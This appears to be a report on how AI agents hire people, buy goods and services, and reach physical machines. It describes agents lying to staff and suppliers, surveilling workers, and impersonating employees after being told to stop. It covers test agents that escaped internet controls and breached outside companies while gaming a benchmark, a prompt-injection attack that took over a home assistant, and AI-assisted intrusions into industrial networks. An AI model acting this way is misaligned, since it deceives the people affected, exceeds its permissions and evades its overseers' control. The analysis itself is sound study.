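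Fortune (2026) describes another Andon Labs project, a café whose lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, held phone interviews and made job offers.

The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. An AI wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. Still, the alleged surveillance illustrates that an agent with access to security cameras can violate an employee's privacy without human help.

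According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed staff schedules without a human approving these decisions first. When a checkout tool broke, Luna referred the problem to what the post calls "the Board". The post also claims that Luna could technically fire its employees. This is poor evidence of how much Luna did alone, because it is a language model's description of its own independence and the company had an interest in making Luna look independent. One of the company's founders told Moneywise that the main aim was to show that "AI is able to hire and manage humans".

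Even if Luna made every decision itself, it had an advantage that an unknown agent would lack: the backing of a real company with a lease, a bank account and a legal identity. Fortune reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two shop workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Someone deciding whether to take the job could look up the firm and visit the premises. An agent operating without its principal's knowledge would have to borrow or fake such backing, or offer only small jobs where nobody asks about it.

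### Help without pay

Agents may also get people to work without paying them. Mehta and Deshkumar found one way by accident when one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid, but the page had gained a follower. Escrow didn't protect the worker, who had done the job without first being hired.

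They suspect that requesters exploit this systematically, since 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no filled places. They may be right, but requesters can close a listing whenever they like, and some may have given up or found help elsewhere. One unpaid follow is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. The trick would also be hard to use for heavy physical work, because few people will move furniture as part of an application.

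People sometimes help because they are curious or because an event sounds fun. The storytelling event mentioned earlier took place in 2025 as part of AI Village, a public experiment in which several models work towards shared goals. It is a closer example of an agent recruiting people than anything in the TaskRabbit transcript, because the models were trying to get an audience. But they only asked people to turn up and listen, which carries little risk and needs no explanation.

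The Halloween parade in Dublin is a weaker example because people ran the website that advertised it, and no agent set out to gather a crowd. AI-generated text may have contributed to the false listing, but a human writer's mistake about the date or place could have brought the same people into the street. The parade shows that false information online can draw a crowd, as hoaxes and misprints had shown long before, but not that an agent can organise one.

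### What workers know about their employer

In February, a worker on RentAHuman could not reliably tell from the website whether his employer was a person. The listings had a field for the type of requester, which was set to "human" on 300 of the 303, including every one that came through an API key or MCP. The labels that YeckehZaare found in May were an improvement, but they came from the users or the platform and did not show who had designed or supervised the job.

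Requesters could also change their names at will. In the May audit, however, 30.9% of the listings required proof of the worker's identity, and 24.4% required the worker to use or verify an outside account. A worker could therefore reveal their name and face to a requester they knew only by a nickname.

Asking whether an employer is an AI may not help, as the TaskRabbit worker discovered. Luna did not tell job applicants that it was an AI, according to AI Directory. Felix Johnson, one of the two people it hired, told Moneywise that he was wary at first because of AI scams in recruitment. After the interview he was "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised". Johnson did learn that an AI had hired him. People can also wrongly believe that an AI has hired them. Futurism found human handlers behind one of the agents on RentAHuman, so someone who takes a job from an agent may be taking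 part in a person's publicity stunt.

Even if workers knew whether their employer was a person or an AI agent, they would not know what the work was for. In the GroundAssist listings, a worker who phones to ask about opening hours could be helping to correct an online map or helping a burglar decide when to break in. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a hypothetical scenario in which a requester divides a harmful plan into such steps and gives each to a different person, none of whom knows about the others.

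Dividing the work suits preparation, such as taking photographs or checking when a building is empty, because each step is innocent by itself. But somebody still has to do the thing that causes the harm. In Leyton this was Rose, who could see that he was pouring petrol around a warehouse. An agent would need either a person willing to do that or a task whose danger the person doing it can't see, such as delivering a sealed package.

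A worker who suspects that something is wrong with a job has few people to ask. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person who can hire, so it is unclear who is responsible for an unlawful job. The worker's best protection may be to insist on the name of a human principal before starting, and to turn the job down if the requester won't give one. But there were about 45 registered workers for every advertised place in February, so the requester could probably find someone who didn't ask.

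## Can an AI agent order goods and services that change the physical world?

An agent often does not need to hire a stranger, because companies already sell most kinds of physical work. A florist will deliver flowers, and a tree surgeon will cut down a tree, for almost anyone who fills in a form and pays. Buying these services is simpler than hiring someone, because the agent needs only a way to pay and a seller that accepts the order.

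### Buying a bicycle battery

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a new battery for her electric bicycle and buy it for no more than $400. The agent could use her own credentials by operating the shop's website in her browser, where she is already logged in, and paying with the card the shop has on file. The shop receives an order from a customer it knows and may have no sign that software placed it. For example, the agent in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, can log in to users' shopping accounts and place orders for them, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

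The other way is a programmatic channel with a payment protocol, a shared format for telling the shop and the bank what the user has agreed to. Google published one, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It records consent in "mandates", which are short, digitally signed documents. The signature lets others check that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this text and that nobody has changed it since. If the user is present, she signs a mandate for the finished basket, which specifies the battery, the shop and the $389 price. If she wants the agent to buy without her, she signs one in advance that sets conditions, such as a compatible battery under $400 by Friday. A further mandate shows the payment network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

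OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in the same month. It gives the seller a token that stands in for the card. The token works only with that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time, so an agent couldn't use it to buy a second battery elsewhere.

The purchase can still fail when the agent tries to place the order, or afterwards. The shop may limit batteries to two per customer, block traffic that looks automated, or cancel an order that seems odd. The bank may decline the payment or send a code to the user's phone, which involves her in the purchase again. The carrier has its own rules for lithium batteries because they can catch fire, and its driver can take the parcel away if nobody signs for it.

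Businesses mostly run these checks to protect themselves against fraud, accidents and unpaid bills. A signed mandate is good evidence that the user agreed to buy a battery, but it doesn't show what she wants the battery for, and a bicycle shop has little reason to ask.

### Eggs and pizzas

An agent can also make a purchase that its user never approved. Desai and Riedl cite a February 2025 *Washington Post* column by Geoffrey Fowler, who let OpenAI's Operator run errands for him. He asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31, including delivery, using his stored card and without asking him first. Requiring a signed mandate might have prevented this, because Fowler had approved only a search.

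Desai and Riedl also discuss the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain's worry that an agent told to order from Domino's might order a thousand pizzas. They think the APIs between agents and sellers do much to prevent rogue purchases, in ways arguably stronger than the law's means of disciplining a human agent. A pizza chain can automatically reject such an order, whatever the agent intended, but each seller sets its own limits, and a wholesaler's business depends on large orders. The shops Andon Labs has set up provide some evidence of what sellers do in practice.

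### Project Vend

In the first phase of *Project Vend*, in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers on the web and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for help with physical work.

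The email tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its employees came to the office to restock the fridge. Phase one is therefore poor evidence that an agent can deal with a company that doesn't know about the experiment. It does show people stocking a fridge with items an agent chose.

The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. On 1 April it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It did refuse orders for what Anthropic calls sensitive items and requests to explain how to make harmful substances. An agent's training can therefore stop a purchase before the agent contacts a seller, although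 these customers were employees trying to make it misbehave for fun.

The December report on phase two of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a better-run business. Claudius now ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for each item, and had a browser to look up prices and delivery times. Anthropic also required it to check these before quoting a price, and counts this among the most effective changes. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

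Even then, Claudius could not pay for anything. Anthropic gave it no payment interface so that it would always check with a human before buying. People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Andon Labs bought a laser machine to etch logos onto the tungsten.

Anthropic tried a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a chief executive who had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Cash rejected more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. This suggests that having one agent approve another's purchases is a weak safeguard, at least if both come from the same developer.

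When an employee proposed agreeing in advance on a price for January onions, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. A payment firm would probably not have caught the problem, because the money and the customer were both genuine.

### A café with real suppliers

In 2026 Andon Labs let its AI agents order from real suppliers without a person approving each purchase. One agent, Luna, bought too many candles for the San Francisco shop, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Another, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and is the lead agent at the company's café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling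 and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers.

Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the tiny café. It ordered far too much bread on some days and missed the bakery's deadline on others, when the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. When AP visited, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs.

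Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent has no record of having placed it. This plausibly explains duplicate orders, and a good stock database might prevent many of them. But the limited window doesn't explain why the agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, as Andon Labs recounts in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. Mona then suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

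This was the closest any of these purchases came to injuring someone, and the staff prevented it. The wholesaler had no reason to refuse an order for eggs. The published accounts don't mention any supplier asking why a small café needed 6,000 napkins. In both cases, the people who received the goods were best placed to notice the mistake.

The other harm was to people's time. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. It also applied to the police for the outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and they sent it back for revision. Willison thinks it is unethical to make suppliers and police officers deal with an experiment they never agreed to join. He wants a human to check any action that affects outsiders. Anthropic had imposed roughly the same rule on Claudius's purchases. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café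 and Business Boomed* adds that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in an employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After it was told to stop, it did the same with another employee's name.

Agents can also do the selling. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 employees with $100 budgets let agents bargain over their unwanted belongings, then exchanged the goods themselves. A market like this has no shopkeeper who might notice a strange order, although an owner could still refuse to hand over an item.

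### Can a shop keep agents out?

Some sellers would rather refuse agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its Comet browser covertly entered customers' accounts and created security risks. Perplexity said Amazon sued to keep its customers from using Comet, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see advertising.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the injunction barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and told the company to destroy data it had obtained there. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon*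 (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order later that month.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The dispute was over who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of how Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers thus direct the clicks, but the user's computer connects to Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and the statute's "whoever" to mean a person rather than a software tool. On this reading, the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help, so Amazon was unlikely to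 win its hacking claim against Perplexity.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit goes back to the trial court.

The ruling is narrow. It interprets a single statute and, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out, rests on the facts presented. It doesn't require Amazon to fill an agent's order, and Amazon can still try to detect and block agents by technical means. The reasoning also depends on a user having told the agent to shop. If an agent opened an account and bought something nobody had asked for, a court would find it harder to treat those actions as the user's.

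### Experiments to order

A service changes something as soon as the supplier performs it, whereas someone has to install a battery before it has any effect. If an agent sends a tree surgeon to the wrong address, the tree surgeon might cut down a neighbour's tree. Some laboratory work is now a service of this kind. Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions over the internet, and robots carry out much of the experiment.

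An early demonstration was Coscientist, a system that chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described in *Nature* in December 2023. It used GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment manuals and write code for laboratory machines. Given a general request, it planned two well-known types of chemical reaction, wrote instructions for a robot that measures and mixes liquids, and corrected its code when the first version failed. The reactions produced the intended substances. The system made the experimental decisions, though people still moved the sample plates between machines.

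OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply, using a method that takes the protein-making machinery out of cells and runs it in a liquid mixture. GPT-5 proposed recipes for the mixture, robots tested them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes over six rounds. The companies say the cost of making the protein fell about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram.

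This is strong evidence that a model with no body can direct physical experiments if the necessary machines are available. GPT-5 planned the experiments, software checked that the machines could carry out each design, and people handled reagents and supervised. Ginkgo's robots made the large number of experiments possible, and a human scientist could also have instructed them. The most important limitation for the question of harm is that Ginkgo had agreed to the project and knew its purpose, so the result doesn't show whether a laboratory would accept work from an agent it had never heard of. The cost figures cover only one protein in one system.

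### Why DNA suppliers check their customers

Biologists routinely order custom DNA by uploading a sequence to the website of a supplier, which makes the molecule and mails it to them. Nearly all of these orders are harmless, but some sequences come from dangerous viruses, bacteria or toxins, and a buyer could misuse them. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, in which an AI orders DNA by email, depends on a supplier filling such an order.

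DNA suppliers that screen their orders use software to compare each sequence with databases of dangerous ones, and staff look into any match. The suppliers also check who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the material, because a vaccine laboratory may need part of a virus, while a buyer with no institution and no explanation probably doesn't. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009 whose members agree to screen both sequences and customers.

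Governments have relied heavily on funding conditions and voluntary guidance. A 2024 United States framework required researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government again proposed making screening a condition of federal funding, and also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission went further in December 2025 and proposed legal duties for suppliers in its Biotech Act.

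These checks are stricter than any in the battery purchase because the supplier asks what the order is for. An agent acting for nobody would have trouble passing them, since it has no laboratory or employer to name. An agent working for a real biologist would order through her account, so the supplier would be checking her. This is less effective if the agent placed the order without her knowledge. To rule that out, the supplier has to contact her before shipping.

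### What an agent adds to a human buyer

An AI agent can rarely buy anything that its principal could not have ordered without it, because it uses the principal's account and money and buys from the same sellers. If agents make purchases more dangerous, it is most likely because they act faster, place more orders, or conceal what the goods are for.

An agent can place an order in seconds, but the battery still takes two days to arrive, and the principal can cancel in that time. Speed matters more when an agent repeats a mistake. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that AI agents might make more frequent and more costly errors than human agents do. In the café, the errors wasted money and shelf space, and the budget limited both.

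A single huge order doesn't require AI, since anyone can buy 6,000 napkins with one click. Agents could make a real difference in placing thousands of different orders, each with its own supplier and correspondence, which would take a person months. Anthropic warned after the first phase of Project Vend that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. For example, a thousand cafés using the same agent could all order eggs they can't cook, or all accept the same defective heater. This is still a prediction, because the documented mistakes come from a handful of shops.

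Hidden purpose is the hardest to assess. Sellers seldom know what a human buyer intends, and human buyers lie. Agents do too. AP reports that an agent in one of Andon Labs' vending simulations lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms. With an agent, though, the person paying may not know the purpose either. A human buyer with a bad plan knows about the plan and may give it away when a supplier asks questions. If an agent bought something for a goal the person paying had never approved, she could answer every question about her intentions honestly and still be wrong about what the goods were for. The agents' bad orders described here came from forgetfulness, poor judgment and eagerness to please, and none of the purchases served an unapproved goal of this kind.

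## Can an AI agent do damage through machines connected to the internet?

If an AI agent can send a valid command to a boiler or pump on a network, the machine usually carries it out. No worker or seller sees the command first, and the machine can't judge whether it is sensible. In the Stockholm café, by contrast, the staff noticed when the agent running it ordered eggs that would have exploded in the oven.

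An agent may have the owner's permission to control a machine, as when a family links its heating to a digital assistant. Without permission, it has to break in, which it might do because a person told it to or because access helps with some other task. An agent with permission needs very little skill but can reach only what the owner has connected, while a skilled intruder might reach a power station.

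### Machines the owner has connected

Google's Gemini assistant can operate lights, heating and other devices in a home if the owner has linked them to it. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) found in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that an outsider could make the assistant operate these devices by hiding instructions in ordinary material that it would read for its user. In their demonstrations, which targeted only the researchers' own accounts, the assistant opened the windows of a flat, switched on the boiler and turned the lights on and off without the user asking for any of this.

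Three of the 14 attacks that Nassi and his co-authors demonstrated involved the home devices. In others, the assistant deleted calendar entries, leaked emails or streamed video of the user to a stranger. The researchers graded each attack for its effects on safety, privacy, money and daily life, and took the worst grade as its overall impact. They graded opening the windows "severe" for safety because a burglar could climb in, and "critical" for privacy because someone could photograph the occupant. They graded the attacks on the boiler and lights "moderate" for safety. They reserved a "critical" safety grade for threats to life, such as a stranger taking over a moving car, and gave it to none of the 14.

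They also scored how easy each attack was, averaging six scores from 0 to 3 for matters such as the equipment, expertise and preparation an attacker would need. A higher average means an easier attack. They then estimated the scores again for an assistant with a set of recommended defences:

likelihood = (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

This average counts as "unlikely", a category that ends at 1.2, and it lowers the window attack's risk from critical to medium. But one more point on any of the five scores still below 3 would raise the average to 1.33 and the risk to high. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, so the defences may help less than the change of category suggests.

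Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and added several defences, including more requests for the user to confirm sensitive actions. It called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14 attacks. Confirmation requests let the user stop the agent before it operates a machine, provided the user reads them before approving.

An agent could also do this kind of damage without an attacker, for example by misunderstanding its user and heating an empty flat for a fortnight. In either case, the best protection may be a limit built into the device, such as a boiler that cannot exceed a safe temperature no matter who sends the command.

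### Code that damaged machines before AI agents

Hackers damaged industrial equipment years before companies sold AI agents. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that year that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. The plant had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the code inside, knowingly or not. An AI agent that acts only online would need the same help to attack a plant like this.

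In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies for several hours. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence. The attackers had spent months inside the companies' networks. Engineers restored power by driving to the substations and switching the equipment back on by hand, which was possible because most of it still worked. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

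These cases show that commands from a computer can destroy machinery and black out a region. They are much weaker evidence that an AI agent could do this alone, because the attackers were probably government teams with months to prepare and people who understood the equipment.

### Ransomware and hospital patients

Criminals with less expertise have harmed hospital patients without controlling any medical equipment. They use ransomware, software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. Doctors may then lose access to records or test results, and the hospital may turn ambulances away.

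The best estimate of what this does to patients comes from Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, who linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. A simple count of deaths during attacks would be misleading because some of those patients would have died anyway. The appendix by Neprash and colleagues describes their comparison group as hospitals that would suffer an attack of their own at least five weeks later. In simplified form, the calculation is:

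effect = change at attacked hospitals − change at hospitals not yet attacked

Hospitals that attackers hit later make a sensible comparison group because hospitals that attackers never hit might differ in size, money or security. The subtraction would also remove any rise in deaths that happened everywhere, such as during a bad flu week.

According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients during the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%. Looking at these patients separately matters because a hospital that postpones routine operations admits sicker patients on average, and more of them would die even if their care were just as good.

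The increase for any one patient is smaller than it sounds. ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly* quotes the researchers as saying that about three in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients die in hospital in normal times, and about four in 100 during an attack. In 2023, the researchers estimated that attacks had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

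A study of so few deaths can't measure the increase in mortality precisely, and its estimates have changed between drafts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ransomware attacks might increase in-hospital mortality by up to 35%* gives a range of 20–35% from a 2023 working paper, while ThreatDown gives 36–55% from another draft. All these versions show an increase, so the evidence that attacks kill patients is better than the evidence on how many. The data also leave out most younger patients. Only 166 attacks on health care between 2016 and 2021, or 44%, had a recorded disruption to patients' care, according to a research brief from the University of Minnesota.

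Ransomware gangs attack hospitals for money, and the deaths are a side effect. One clinic, whose manager spoke to New Hampshire Public Radio (2023), negotiated its ransom down from $1.5 million to $435,000 over a weekend and was running again by the end of Monday. An AI agent that locked a hospital's records could likewise cause physical harm without wanting to hurt anyone or knowing how a ventilator works. It would only need enough skill to break into an ordinary office network.

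### People who used agents to break in

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

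GTG-1002 sought information, and Anthropic reported no physical damage. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes produced login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic makes Claude, so its estimate of Claude's share of the work is hard to verify. Even so, a team that needs people for only a few decisions can attack more targets at once.

An attack on a Mexican water utility came closer to physical equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, examines the attack on the utility that serves the Monterrey area. The attacker was already inside the office network and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a system that connected the office to the industrial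 side and identified it as a valuable target. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) points out that nobody had explicitly told Claude to look for industrial systems.

Claude then tried to get into that system and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls, so no physical harm followed. But the attacker had shown no real knowledge of industrial equipment, and Claude supplied that knowledge within hours. A criminal looking for data to steal could come across a water supply this way without having thought of attacking one.

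Dragos also concludes that current models bring no new techniques for attacking industrial systems, and says it has not seen real attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. These findings are more believable because Dragos sells protection against such attacks and has little reason to play them down.

Reports of a later attack give too little detail to classify it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, were down for days after "an AI-powered hack". The phrase could mean an agent acting alone or a person who asked a chatbot for help. If payments stopped, claimants could lose money they were entitled to, which would be a serious non-physical harm.

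### Agents that broke in without being told to

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had set them cybersecurity tests and reduced their usual safeguards, but had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into other outside systems.

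The agents were trying to do well in a test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's data for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, later concluded that they seemed to have focused more on how the test was scored than on stealing the answers. METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which about 700 joined the attack.

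METR wrote its analysis with another research group, Redwood Research, at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July. This excludes the earlier period when the behaviour developed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the behaviour to May, more than two months before the break-in, and Axios reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs.

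None of these accounts mentions an injury or damaged equipment. The attack is strong evidence that agents can break into a real company to pursue a goal their developer never approved, but weak evidence of how the agents most customers use would behave, because OpenAI had chosen hacking tasks and weakened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the protections on its public products would have detected what the agents were doing.

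These agents also had no reason to interfere with a pump or a power line, because doing so would not have improved their score. An agent with a similar aim would be more likely to endanger people by accident than on purpose, for instance by disabling a hospital's server while searching it for information.

Anthropic also lost control of some of its tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that the company disclosed the breaches at the end of July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, and malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. As at OpenAI, the developer had set the tasks, and the reported effects were on computers.

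The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in its own evaluations. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. The worst was an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off their filters against hacking, so the figures show what can happen under permissive conditions but are little evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do the same.

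### Tests on simulated networks

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with no real victims. It has published results on three. The Last Ones is a company network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and turbines. Zero Energy is a better-protected company network that AISI built later.

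| Range | Model and date of report | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | None |
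| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack, is the range most relevant to physical harm. In April, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the simulation, so the test didn't measure how well it could handle the industrial part (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). A month later, a newer version of the model completed the whole simulation (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

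Three successes in ten are a small sample. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. A modest rate may still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 30% success rate, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. In a real plant, though, the first failure might alert the staff, who could disconnect the system before the second attempt. AISI's two earlier ranges had no active defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It also started with network access, which a real attacker would have to gain.

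AISI made Zero Energy harder. Its network had automated protection on its machines, separate sections for office, management and research, and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take administrative control of the research section without login details. According to Engadget, AISI spent five months on the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while one by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Hiring skilled people to do the same work would cost far more, so the expense would do little to limit the number of attempts.

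The models had some help. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error also let them start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into "any hardened organization today". But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. Many real networks are less secure than the simulation.

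Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, but it is relevant to hospitals and other places where losing the office computers is itself dangerous. At a power station or chemical plant, an intruder who has broken into the office computers still has to reach the industrial equipment.

### From the office network to the physical process

A plant's office network holds emails, bills and personnel files. The control system is usually on a separate network with few connections to it. An intruder has to find a way across, then work out what the equipment does, since a controller may identify a valve only by a number. Even a correct command may not have the intended effect, because local switches, mechanical limits and safety systems can override it, and operators can take over by hand.

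Each of these barriers has stopped or limited an attack. In Monterrey, Claude failed to get through the connection between the networks. In 2017, hackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the controllers shut the plant down before anyone was hurt. In Ukraine, the attackers got through to the equipment, but people with keys to the substations restored power within hours.

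The best evidence that an agent can get past such barriers comes from Booz Allen, an American defence contractor that also sells cybersecurity services. It built an isolated copy of a factory network in its laboratory, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the testers told the models where the network began and ended but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight attack objectives. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control and moved it.

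This experiment shows that an agent with no body can break into a control system and make a real machine move. A person had to approve each physical action, so the testers could have stopped any movement, but this approval did not make the models more capable. Some defences worked for a time. One controller refused a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. The models often found ways around such defences, mostly with methods that a skilled engineer would already know.

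The account comes from Booz Allen, which sells protection against such attacks and designed the laboratory used in the test. Moving a robot arm is also not enough to injure someone. A factory robot usually works behind a fence, with an emergency stop nearby, and an attacker who wanted to hurt a worker would need to know when someone was inside the fence. Overfilling a tank or stopping a cooling pump might need less precise timing, but Booz Allen's test doesn't show that a model could cause a disaster by doing either.

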